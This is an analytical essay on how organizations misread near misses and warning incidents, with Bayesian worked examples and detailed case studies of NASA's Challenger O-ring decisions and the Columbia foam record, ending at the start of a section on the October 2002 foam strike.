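# Why organizations discount warning incidents: normalization of deviance, disaster myopia and AI developers

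## What a warning incident can and cannot tell an organization

A warning incident is a failure or anomaly that does little harm but shows that a much worse outcome is possible. Investigators often find that such incidents occurred in the months or years before a disaster. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004), the record of a US workshop, gives as examples of such disasters the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Concorde crash. Tinsley (2023) writes in *Lessons learned in blood* that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow a near miss, and that organizations often make no changes after the near miss, sometimes because of bad leadership but also for more basic psychological reasons.

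Small failures matter because large ones are too rare to learn from. In *Learning from samples of one or fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) studied how organizations draw lessons when they have few events to learn from. A nuclear operator, for example, cannot wait for several meltdowns before drawing conclusions. Minor failures happen more often, they usually leave the equipment intact for inspection, and witnesses tend to speak more freely about them. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are among the latest organizations that must decide what to do with minor failures.

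After an accident, people tend to believe that anyone watching beforehand should have seen it as likely, which psychologists call hindsight bias. An investigator who works backwards from a wreck will nearly always find a warning, but few people search the files of organizations whose warnings came to nothing. So the fact that a warning came before a disaster does not show that ignoring it was foolish, which depends on how much evidence of danger the warning gave at the time.

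### Near misses and outcome bias

Specialists define "near miss" differently. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) describes an almost complete progression of events, in which one further event would have produced an accident. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) describes an event that had a nontrivial chance of ending in disaster but, by luck, did not. The European Union's NIS2 Directive, a cybersecurity law, has a broader definition. According to *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026), it also covers events that somebody successfully prevented, so a break-in stopped by a working control would count.

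The narrower sense is more useful for judging what an organization ought to have learned. A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster and did not, partly by chance. Every near miss is a warning incident, but many warning incidents never come close to disaster. Observers can see the same near miss as resilient ("the system held") or vulnerable ("we were lucky"). Tinsley and colleagues describe this contrast as one between a disaster that did not occur and a disaster that almost happened.

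Outcome bias is the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known when it was made. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave people descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles together with the results, and asked them to rate the thinking behind each decision. The raters understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the result should have made no difference, yet they rated the same decision more favourably when it had ended well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a preregistered replication of the first of those experiments with 692 participants, compared with 20 in the original. After a near miss, outcome bias makes an organization's decision to go ahead look like a good one because it ended well.

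### How a warning fails

A warning can fail because nobody reports it to the people who could act on it. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, a relief valve stuck open and the operators misread the signals for a time. The managers documented the event and learned from it but told nobody outside the plant, and a year and a half later a stuck valve confused operators at Three Mile Island. The law can encourage this kind of silence, because a written record that a company knew of a problem and did nothing adds to its liability after an accident. The National Academy of Engineering notes that some organizations may therefore prefer to pass on such news by word of mouth.

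An organization reclassifies a warning when the people responsible examine it and judge it acceptable. NASA's engineers and managers came to accept the risk of insulating foam breaking off and striking the shuttle at launch, before one such strike led to the loss of Columbia in 2003.

A warning is overridden when some people believe it but others overrule them. The night before the Challenger launch in 1986, engineers advised against flying in the cold because they were worried about erosion of the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Managers overruled them.

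Some cases do not fit neatly into these categories. The Academy's volume describes cases, collected by the disaster researchers Turner and Pidgeon, in which outsiders foresaw a danger, complained and were dismissed. One ended in a slide of mine waste that killed 144 people. Those complaints were reported but hardly examined. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) covers similar ground under the labels epistemic blind spots, risk denial and structural impediment. The categories are worth separating because the remedies differ. A better reporting channel would have helped the operators at Three Mile Island, but it would have done little for engineers whose managers had already heard them out.

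### Why a survived near miss is both bad and good news

Reclassifying a warning is the hardest of these failures to judge from outside, because sometimes it is correct. The National Academy of Engineering calls accident precursors "inherently ambiguous". A hazard arose, which is evidence of danger, but no accident followed, which is evidence that something stopped it. Simple arithmetic shows how far each should change an organization's estimate of the risk.

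Take an activity that an organization repeats many times. In each run a hazard may start, and if it does, a barrier either stops it or fails. A barrier here is anything that stands between the hazard and the harm, such as a backup seal, an alarm or an attentive employee. Real systems have several layers, and in the "Swiss cheese" picture of the psychologist James Reason an accident happens when the holes in all of them line up. One layer is enough for the arithmetic:

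P(accident) = P(hazard starts) × P(barrier fails)

The formula assumes that the two are independent, so that whatever starts the hazard does not also weaken the barrier.

The organization knows neither probability exactly. The Beta distribution is a standard way to represent an uncertain belief about a probability. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b). When new evidence comes in, a increases by the number of times the event happened, and b by the number of times it did not.

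Suppose the organization starts with a Beta(1, 19) prior for the probability of the hazard, which has a mean of 0.05. It has no idea whether the barrier works, so its prior for the probability that the barrier fails is Beta(1, 1), which has a mean of 0.5. It therefore estimates the accident risk per run as 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025.

Now it completes 20 runs. The hazard starts in 5 of them, and the barrier stops it each time. The belief about the hazard becomes Beta(6, 34), with a mean of 6/40, or 0.15, which is three times the earlier mean. The belief about barrier failure becomes Beta(1, 6), with a mean of 1/7, or about 0.143. The accident risk is now 0.15 × 0.143, or about 0.021.

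A second organization has the same starting beliefs but sees 20 clean runs. Its belief about the hazard becomes Beta(1, 39), with a mean of 0.025. Nothing has tested its barrier, so its estimate for the barrier stays at 0.5, and the accident risk is 0.025 × 0.5 = 0.0125.

Near misses are therefore worse news than a clean record, and the first organization faces about 1.7 times the risk of the second. Yet its estimate of the risk is one seventh lower than when it began. This is reasonable, because it started with no idea whether the barrier worked and has since watched it work five times. But it should not treat the slightly lower risk as safe. If the true risk were 0.021 per run, the chance of at least one accident in 50 runs would be about 65%.

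How reassured an organization should be depends heavily on what it knew beforehand. If long experience had shown that the barrier fails about half the time (say Beta(50, 50)), seeing it hold five times would barely change that estimate, and almost all of the news would be bad. The news would be almost all good if long experience had established that the hazard's frequency was near 0.05 (say Beta(50, 950)).

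| What the organization already knew | Risk before | After 20 clean runs | After 20 runs, 5 hazards, all stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little about either | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.021 |
| The barrier's failure rate | 0.025 | 0.0125 | 0.071 |
| The hazard's frequency | 0.025 | 0.0245 | 0.008 |

The bottom row may explain why, in a 2025 study by Schuetz and colleagues that van Steen and colleagues summarize, investors valued firms more highly after a ransomware attack nearly succeeded than when no attack had taken place. If investors assume that criminals will eventually try every firm, they learn nothing about the hazard from a failed attempt, but they do get good news about the firm's defences. The investors may not have reasoned this way, however.

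An accident count alone cannot separate how often a hazard starts from how often the barrier against it fails. An accident rate of 1 in 100 runs could mean that the hazard starts in every run and a barrier stops it 99 times in 100, or that it starts once in 100 runs and there is no barrier. *Preprocessing and Capability–Risk Coupling in an Event-Synchronized Dual-Frontend Speech Sensor System* derives the same point for a device that turns speech into motion. Such a device can look safe simply because it loses the words of a dangerous request before the stage where it would have to refuse. Near misses are valuable partly because they let people see both the hazard starting and the barrier stopping it.

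### What breaks the reassurance

The reassurance rests on five holds, and it is worth only as much as those holds reveal about the next run.

The simplest way for this inference to fail is for conditions to change. If a barrier has held five times in mild weather, at low speed or against clumsy attackers, that is little evidence that it will hold in frost, at high speed or against skilled ones. If the new conditions differ enough, the estimated chance that the barrier fails returns to 0.5 while the hazard estimate stays at 0.15, so the risk is 0.075, three times the original figure. Computer security always has this problem because, as van Steen and colleagues point out, attackers adapt their tactics.

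A barrier may also weaken with use. The calculation assumes that the probability of failure is fixed, but a seal can erode a little each time, and a guard can grow used to alarms. Suppose a barrier fails with probability 0.05 on its first use, and that this probability rises by 0.10 with each later use. The barrier has about a 22% chance of surviving five uses in a row. If it does, it has a 55% chance of failing on the sixth. An organization that counts successes would grow more confident as the barrier became less reliable.

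Sometimes luck averts a disaster. *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC) by Degree of Hazard*, a table of US aviation statistics, grades a case as "critical" only if chance, and no act of the pilot, prevented the collision. In 1985 pilots reported 758 near midair collisions, of which 180 were critical, so nearly a quarter of them were not evidence of good flying. Luck also helped limit the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, which van Steen and colleagues use as an example of human vigilance. Thieves sent fraudulent payment orders for almost a billion dollars, and an alert employee of Deutsche Bank queried one because the thieves had misspelled "foundation" as "fandation". The query prevented further losses of some 850 to 870 million dollars.

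If luck is steady, the frequency of past escapes is a fair guide to the future. When the sky is usually empty, for example, near misses will usually stay near misses. The mistake is to credit the barrier for those escapes and then rely on it when the sky is crowded. For a run without lucky escapes, the right figure is again 0.075.

The assumption that failures are independent can also be wrong. A flood may disable both the main pump and its backup, and a risk model that multiplies their failure rates will then greatly underestimate the risk. Warning incidents can reveal this error, because failures that share a cause will occur together more often than the model predicts. The National Academy of Engineering recommends precursor data partly for this reason.

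### Rational and mistaken discounting

An organization can rationally discount a warning incident if it counts both that the hazard occurred and that the barrier held, has grounds to think the barrier will hold again, and lowers its estimate no more than the evidence allows. Counting only that the barrier held is a mistake. In the worked example, an organization that updated its belief about the barrier but left the hazard at 0.05 would get 0.007, a third of the correct figure. Counting the hazard but ignoring the times the barrier held gives 0.075. After a near miss, this error is less common than the first, though some safety staff make it, and 0.075 is the correct figure if the conditions have changed.

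Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, distinguish calculated risk from felt risk. They concluded from their experiments that near misses make people feel less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the risk. After a near miss, an organization could therefore mistakenly act as if the danger had shrunk, even if its risk estimate is still accurate.

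There are three main accounts of how organizations mistakenly discount warnings. Normalization of deviance, a term of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, is the process by which a group gradually comes to accept results that its own standards once ruled out. Disaster myopia, a term of the economists Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring, is a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of rare, large shocks. They traced it to the availability heuristic (judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind) and the threshold heuristic (treating a small enough probability as zero). Tinsley, Dillon and their colleagues studied the third, the misreading of near misses, in which people treat a lucky escape as a success.

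All three accounts assume that somebody misjudged the risk, but rival explanations do not require this. Under production pressure, managers may understand a warning and carry on because a delay would lose them a contract or make them miss a deadline. van Steen and colleagues trace a related idea to the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who argued that organizations under economic and workload pressure drift towards the limits of acceptable performance without a clear view of the risks. Expected rescue is another explanation. A bank that counts on the government to cover its worst losses can estimate the risk correctly and still find the gamble attractive. Better risk estimates would change little in that bank, because its decision-makers do not expect to pay for the disaster.

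## The Challenger launch decision, 1986

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, known as the Rogers Commission, traced the loss to a joint in the right booster rocket, where hot gas had destroyed the rubber seals. Engineers had known since 1977 that joints of this type did not work as designed, and since 1981 they had found burned seals in boosters recovered from successful flights. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan developed the idea of normalization of deviance to explain why NASA kept launching.

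### The joint and its two seals

Two solid-fuel boosters lifted each shuttle off the pad. Morton Thiokol built them in Utah under contract to NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster held its fuel in four steel cases, which workers stacked at the launch site and connected at what were called field joints. The rim of one case fitted into a U-shaped groove on the next. Two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed the gap, and a layer of heat-resistant putty shielded them from the burning fuel. At ignition the rising pressure would squeeze the air behind the putty and force the primary O-ring into the gap. The secondary ring was there in case the primary failed. A similar joint with two rings connected the nozzle to the rest of the booster.

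Neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, so by the design's standard any burn mark on them meant that something had gone wrong.

Thiokol had borrowed much of the design from the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with an excellent record. In the Titan joint, however, the insulation of neighbouring cases fitted tightly together and took most of the pressure before it reached the single O-ring, while the shuttle's rings had only putty in front of them. Thiokol and NASA still cited the Titan's record when they argued that the shuttle's joint was safe.

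### Nine years of damage, fixes and waivers

The problem first appeared in a ground test in 1977, when Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. Its engineers had calculated that the pressure would close the joint and squeeze the rings harder. Instead, the metal faces bent apart by up to 0.052 inches, an effect engineers called joint rotation. Thiokol did not expect this to cause significant problems and planned no further tests of it.

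Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed and reported in October 1977 that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to superiors in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either memo. In 1979 Ray also visited an O-ring manufacturer, whose staff thought Thiokol was asking the ring to do more than it was designed to do.

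In 1980 NASA put the joint in category 1R, for parts that have a backup but whose complete failure could destroy the shuttle. After more tests, Marshall's managers accepted in December 1982 that the secondary ring might not seal once the joint had rotated, and they moved the joint to category 1, for parts without a backup. NASA's rules required a backup for a part like this, so the shuttle programme needed a waiver, which headquarters signed in March 1983, days before the next launch. Managers at NASA and Thiokol still treated the secondary ring as a backup in nearly all circumstances.

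Meanwhile the shuttle had begun to fly. Ships recovered the boosters from the sea after each launch, so engineers could take the joints apart and look at the rings. The table lists the most important findings.

| Launch and joint temperature | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981, 70°F | 0.053 inches of erosion in a primary field-joint ring, the deepest ever seen in a field joint | Marshall gave it no tracking number, and managers left it out of the next review at headquarters |
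| February 1984, 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches; NASA accepted that some would occur |
| January 1985, 53°F | Gas past primary rings in both boosters, and the first heat damage to a secondary ring | Thiokol linked the damage to cold and called the risk acceptable |
| April 1985, 75°F | A primary nozzle ring that had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inches, and a secondary ring that had lost 0.032 | Marshall imposed a launch constraint and waived it for each of the next six flights |
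| October 1985, 75°F | Soot past the primary rings of two field joints | Managers did not mention it at the next headquarters review |
| January 1986, 58°F | Erosion in a field joint | Challenger launched 16 days later |

The 1984 decision allowed 0.090 inches of erosion in a design that had allowed none. It was justified by a laboratory test in which a ring with a cut 0.095 inches deep had still sealed, so the margin was only about 5%. (Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing.) In April 1985 a nozzle ring lost almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the calculation covered only rings that had sealed, and this one had not. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on the Presidential Commission, pointed out to him that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the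 field joints was also suspect.

Mulloy blamed the leak check. Before a launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they held. At low pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring, so NASA raised the pressure in the field joints from 50 or 100 pounds per square inch to 200. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty, and at ignition the holes focused jets of hot gas on the rings. Inspectors found one damaged field joint in the first nine flights. Once the higher pressure became standard, more than half of the flights had one. In the nozzle joints, where NASA also raised the pressure, the share of flights with damage rose from 12% to 56%, and then to 88% after a further increase. Officials at both organizations knew that the check made erosion more likely, but they kept it because they wanted proof that the rings sealed. The check probably also made erosion look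 less alarming, since they could attribute the damage to a cause they understood.

After the 53°F flight of January 1985, the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly inspected the joints and found that the grease between the rings had turned black. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature had made gas more likely to get past the ring, and that the same could happen on the next flight. For the review at headquarters on 21 February, managers cut Thiokol's 18-page analysis to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

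Thiokol then tested how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. In a launch the rings had to seal within a fraction of a second.

By the summer of 1985 some of Thiokol's engineers were alarmed. Boisjoly wrote to the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, that without a dedicated team to fix the joint the company risked losing a flight. Lund set up a task force in August. That month Thiokol and Marshall also briefed headquarters on all the known damage. They described the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint as the most critical problem, but recommended that the shuttle keep flying. In October the manager Robert Ebeling began a report on the task force's progress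 with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

### Vaughan's five-step cycle

Vaughan found the same sequence of steps recurring in this history. The response to the flight of February 1984 is an example:

1. A signal of danger appears. Inspectors found charred O-rings.
2. Somebody officially acknowledges it. Thiokol filed a problem report.
3. Engineers review the evidence. They compared the predicted maximum of 0.090 inches with the 0.095 inches that a ring had survived in the laboratory.
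4. Managers officially accept the risk. Headquarters approved the next flight on the understanding that some erosion might occur.
5. The shuttle launches. It flew in April 1984 and came back safely.

When the next warning sign appeared, the reviewers compared it with the level they had accepted last time and no longer with the original design, in which hot gas never reached the O-rings.

NASA's procedures encouraged this. Mulloy testified that a launch constraint obliged him to show that the latest damage was within the programme's "experience base" and that the earlier analysis still held. Damage that resembled earlier damage could therefore pass without a new argument. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme one level above Marshall, testified that the booster project did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so no anomaly reports on it passed from one flight to the next.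 The single chart of February 1985 cited the March 1984 review to justify the risk. The joint was designed to have no erosion, but nobody had to defend the erosion at any of these points.

People inside an organization have difficulty telling normalization of deviance from ordinary learning. Vaughan told Davies (1996), in an interview about her book, that ground tests could not simulate all the forces of a flight, so aerospace engineers "really learn by doing". Once a seal erodes, engineers are right to revise a prediction of no erosion. NASA's mistake was to revise its standard in small steps without anyone checking how far it had moved from the original. In terms of the two-factor risk calculation, its managers learned from each safe return that the seal had held, but gave too little weight to how often hot gas was reaching it.

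### Three causes of the drift

According to Vaughan, three causes combined to keep the cycle going. One was the culture of the work group, the engineers and managers who dealt with the joint from day to day. *System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter comparing the Challenger and Columbia accidents, explains why the evidence did not alarm them. Some signals were mixed. In the autumn of 1984, for example, two clean flights followed a damaged one, which could suggest that the problem was under control. Other signals were weak because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Thiokol described the conditions before the 53°F flight as the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the damage became so frequent that it looked routine, and it did not stand out because almost every mission came back with anomalies of some kind.

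Vaughan calls the second cause the culture of production. NASA depended on Congress for its annual budget and needed to show that the shuttle could keep to a schedule, so compromises between cost, schedule and safety became a normal part of the work. NASA had chosen Thiokol in 1973 largely for its low cost, although the agency's evaluators ranked the company last of four bidders on design, development and verification. The agency stopped flights for plainly dangerous problems, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not for a long study of an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. The people involved also took comfort in having followed every procedure.

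The third cause, structural secrecy, is the way an organization's layers keep overseers from seeing how serious a problem is, even if nobody intends to conceal anything. Before each launch, Thiokol certified its boosters to project managers at Marshall, who reported to the programme manager in Houston, who reported to headquarters. Each level relied on the analysis of the level below and saw a shorter version of it. The safety staff depended on funding from the organization they were supposed to check, and they learned of a problem only when engineers called it serious.

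Vaughan's claim in *System Effects* that everyone at NASA knew about the problem and its history seems too strong. The chief astronaut, John Young, wrote of a "secret seal" that nobody he knew had heard of. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a design change in 1982 if he had known that the joint had no reliable backup. Both men gave these accounts after the accident, when it was more comfortable not to have known, but the shrinking charts make them plausible.

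### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted an overnight low of about 22°F and about 26°F at the planned launch time the next morning. Ebeling called Thiokol's engineers together in Utah, and they agreed that these temperatures were far outside their experience. They had less than an hour to prepare fourteen charts, according to Boisjoly's account for the Online Ethics Center.

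The main conference call began at 8:45 p.m. Eastern time and linked Thiokol in Utah, Marshall in Alabama and the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber is harder and moves more slowly, and compared sealing the joint with it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. If the primary ring was slow to seal, the joint might rotate before the secondary ring could take over. Lund then recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance, notes that Thiokol had never before advised against a launch.

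NASA's managers criticized Thiokol's reasoning. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol was using data it had previously presented in support of launches. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Mulloy objected that there was no launch rule for joint temperature, that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch after 24 successful flights, and that under such a rule the shuttle might have to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

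Thiokol's proposed lower limit of 53°F was a weak point in its case, because the flight at that temperature had suffered the worst leakage past the rings so far. The engineers chose it because it was the lowest temperature at which they had flight experience. This supports Vaughan's theory, since the people arguing against the launch also used a previously accepted flight as their baseline.

Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes off the line, and the break lasted about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson continued to object, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot. Jerald Mason, the senior manager in the room, said that they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching. They reasoned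 that rings had sealed in tests with 0.125 inches cut out of them. They also reasoned that the secondary ring was in position to seal if the primary failed, although NASA had formally stopped counting on the secondary three years earlier.

At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out a recommendation to launch. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, had argued with Mulloy and Reinartz there during the break and did so again after the call. Soon afterwards Mulloy telephoned Aldrich to say that rough seas were keeping the recovery ships from their positions, but he did not mention the O-rings. The shuttle lifted off at 11:38 the next morning, with the joint at an estimated 31°F.

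### What the temperature record showed

On the call, the two sides looked only at flights with O-ring damage. *Examples and applications*, a set of university statistics notes, explains that they left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights contained no information about the effect of temperature.

Those flights were in fact essential. Simonoff (1999), in a teaching note, lists the 23 earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered. Seven of them had damage to the field-joint rings:

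| Joint temperature | Flights | Flights with damage | Damaged rings per damaged flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 | 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| 66–81°F | 19 | 3 | 1, 1, 2 |

To find out whether cold makes damage more likely, we have to compare the damaged flights at each temperature with all the flights at that temperature. The last column includes only flights with damage, so it shows one or two damaged rings at every temperature and makes cold seem to matter little. All four cold flights had damage, against 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had no effect and the seven damaged flights were scattered at random among the 23, the chance that they would include the four coldest is C(19,3)/C(23,7), or about 0.4%. This slightly overstates the case, because the 63°F cutoff was chosen after seeing the data, but the pattern is strong for such a small sample.

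Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, asked what a proper analysis of the 23 flights would have predicted for 31°F. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of an event changes with some other quantity. One version treats each flight as six trials, one for each primary field-joint ring, and assumes that every ring has the same probability p of damage at a given temperature T and that the rings are independent of one another. The log of the odds of damage then changes in a straight line with temperature. Fitting this model to the data that Simonoff lists gives

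ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 T

The estimated probability of damage to each ring is about 3% at 75°F, 14% at 60°F and 82% at 31°F. At 31°F, about five of the six rings would be damaged on average.

Damage to a ring does not by itself destroy a shuttle, because gas must also get past the primary ring and then the secondary. Dalal and colleagues therefore also estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure. They put it at at least 13% at 31°F, and at least 2% if NASA had waited for 60°F.

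These estimates are uncertain because no shuttle had flown below 53°F, and the figure for 31°F assumes that the curve continues in the same way for another 22 degrees. The statisticians also had hindsight, since they knew which joint had failed. Their result is still a fair test of what the participants could have learned, because it used only data from before the accident. A University of Waterloo statistics course uses their paper to teach the danger of judging a trend from part of the data.

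A 2% risk of catastrophe at 60°F would be alarming for a vehicle that NASA planned to fly many times a year. Yet at that risk, 24 flights in a row would all succeed about 62% of the time, so 24 successful flights were weak evidence that the joint was safe. Waiting for warmer weather would probably have saved Challenger, but it would not have fixed the joint.

Writers disagree about why nobody did this analysis beforehand. The design theorist Edward Tufte argued that the engineers had the information but displayed it badly. *Representation and Misrepresentation* quotes a reviewer of his book who concluded that a simple graph could have saved seven lives. Aerossurance says it is unclear how much of the data anyone had gathered in one place by that night. The engineers had little time, but NASA had had years and was not in the habit of doing this kind of analysis. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger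 Disaster* (1989) describes the agency's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis and quotes its former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying that statistics "don't count for anything".

### Cultural drift or managerial wrongdoing

Vaughan, who had studied corporate crime, told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that NASA's managers had looked "amoral" and "calculating" to her in the published report. She changed her mind in the archives, where she found that the actions she had thought were rule violations followed NASA's rules. For example, waiving a constraint, which sounds to outsiders like ignoring it, was a formal procedure that required a written justification.

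The Presidential Commission put much of the blame on communication. Thiokol's objections, the launch constraint and its six waivers never reached Aldrich, the launch director Gene Thomas or Jesse Moore, the headquarters official responsible for the launch. Thomas testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the temperature limit. The Commission also found that Marshall tended to keep problems to itself, and that Thiokol's managers reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer. Thiokol's contract imposed a $10 million penalty for a launch delay, according to *40 years after Challenger* (The Public's Radio, 2026). Many journalists also suspected pressure from the White House, but according to Aerossurance nobody has proved it.

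Vaughan replies that the Commission blamed individual managers for what the organization's structure produced. Mulloy testified that the O-ring question broke no launch rule and so belonged at his level, and the system did work that way. Vaughan also criticizes the Commission for treating schedule pressure as something NASA brought on itself, when the White House and Congress had set the budgets. Events in 1985 support her on communication. The August briefing gave headquarters a history of the O-ring damage that the Commission itself considered detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight, but headquarters kept flying the shuttle. Given what Thomas said, better communication might well have stopped this launch, but it is much less clear that it would have grounded the shuttle until the joint was redesigned.

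The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the decisions to "a kind of Russian roulette". He argued that when the shuttle flew with erosion and nothing happened, managers took the risk to be lower and relaxed their standards for the next flight. The record contains considerable evidence for this. Mulloy agreed under questioning that the criteria for flight had loosened as the damage grew. When the nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, far more than the model allowed, NASA found an explanation specific to that joint and kept trusting its calculation for the other joints.

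Vaughan's answer to Feynman, which Aerossurance quotes, is that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'" and that engineering analysis and the success of later missions had convinced both engineers and managers that it was safe to fly. Vaughan and Feynman agree that safe returns strengthened this belief, but they differ on how much the engineering analysis contributed. Vaughan is right that the participants did not think they were gambling. But in 1985 the analysis failed a clear test and they still concluded that it was safe to fly, which suggests that by then their confidence rested largely on the record of safe returns, as Feynman said.

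Boisjoly and McDonald provide the strongest evidence of wrongdoing. Boisjoly testified that no engineer in the room spoke in favour of launching and that the managers did not consult him about the final charts. He also testified that NASA, which normally required a contractor to show that its hardware was ready, had instead required Thiokol to show that it would fail. Lund confirmed this, saying that he realized only days later that the roles had switched, and that he could not prove absolutely that the motor would not work. McDonald told the NASA managers at Kennedy that he would not want to explain to a board of inquiry why he had approved a launch outside the conditions for which the motor had qualified. These accounts describe managers overriding engineers' objections, which the theory of drift does not explain away.

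In a passage from her book that Davies quotes, Vaughan replies that the attention paid to managers distracted people from the earlier years, when "engineers and managers together developed a definition of the situation" that let them carry on. Boisjoly's testimony partly supports this. He said that bench tests of the rings in the first 170 milliseconds after ignition had been his "comfort basis" for continuing to fly within the range of past experience. However, the agreement was never complete. Ray had objected since 1977, and Ebeling testified that he had wanted to stop shipping motors but had not told the right people.

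One episode from the last weeks fits neither account neatly, because it could have happened without anyone believing that the joint was safe, if people simply wanted fewer open problems on the list. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months, and Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem although nobody had solved it. The Thiokol engineer Brian Russell told Rogers that he had done it because he was asked to. Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January, five days before the launch. Mulloy and a colleague testified that this was a clerical error and that they had rejected the proposal. Whatever the reason, the launch constraint did not appear as an open item in Challenger's final review.

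The evidence therefore supports drift as the explanation for the years up to 1985 and an override for the final night. The drift also made the override easier, because Mulloy could answer the engineers with the Titan's record, the laboratory tests and two dozen successful flights, all of which Thiokol itself had used to justify earlier launches.

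## The loss of Columbia, 2003

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing all seven people aboard. Sixteen days earlier, 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing, which then could not withstand the heat of re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how NASA had kept flying shuttles even though foam had been falling off since the first flight in 1981. NASA had also had 17 years to learn from the loss of Challenger.

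### The foam record

The shuttle's external tank held liquid oxygen and hydrogen so cold that ice would have formed on bare metal, broken off at launch and hit the shuttle. To prevent this, the manufacturer covered the tank with foam, mostly an inch or two thick. Workers hand-shaped thicker foam wedges, called bipod ramps, around the forward fittings that connected the tank to the shuttle.

The design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew. The designers assumed that only tiny pieces would hit the heat shield, so they required almost no impact resistance. The shield consisted mainly of tiles, some so fragile that a thumbnail would mark them, with carbon-composite panels along the front edges of the wings.

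No flight met these rules. After the first flight, workers had to replace more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have struggled to clear the shuttle for launch if they had known what the tank would shed. Cameras recorded foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which pictures exist. On average, a shuttle came back with 143 marks in its tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across. The left bipod ramp shed foam on at least 7 of the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about 10%. Nobody noticed two of these losses until the Board asked NASA to review its old film.

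After a flight, NASA could declare a problem an In-Flight Anomaly. One of its offices then had to solve the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch.

| Flight | What happened | How NASA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | A 19-by-12-inch piece of the ramp came off | Anomaly, closed once workers had repaired the tiles |
| December 1988 | Debris from a booster knocked off a tile | Anomaly, closed because later boosters would have a better coating |
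| June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece of the ramp came off, and the shuttle returned with the largest area of tile damage so far | One office closed it as an "accepted risk", another as no safety issue |
| November 1997 | The shuttle returned with 308 marks, 109 of them over an inch | Anomaly, left open during nine flights of attempted fixes, then closed as an accepted risk |
| October 2002 | A 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of the ramp hit a booster | No anomaly, only an "action" to find the cause |

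In 1983 NASA repaired the damaged tiles and closed the anomaly without doing anything to stop more foam from falling. By 1990 it was calling foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning work to do between flights, and in 1992 it launched for the first time with a foam anomaly still open. In 1993 it closed two more foam anomalies because it considered the damage "in-family", or within past experience. Managers had reasoned the same way about the booster joint before Challenger.

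### The strike of October 2002

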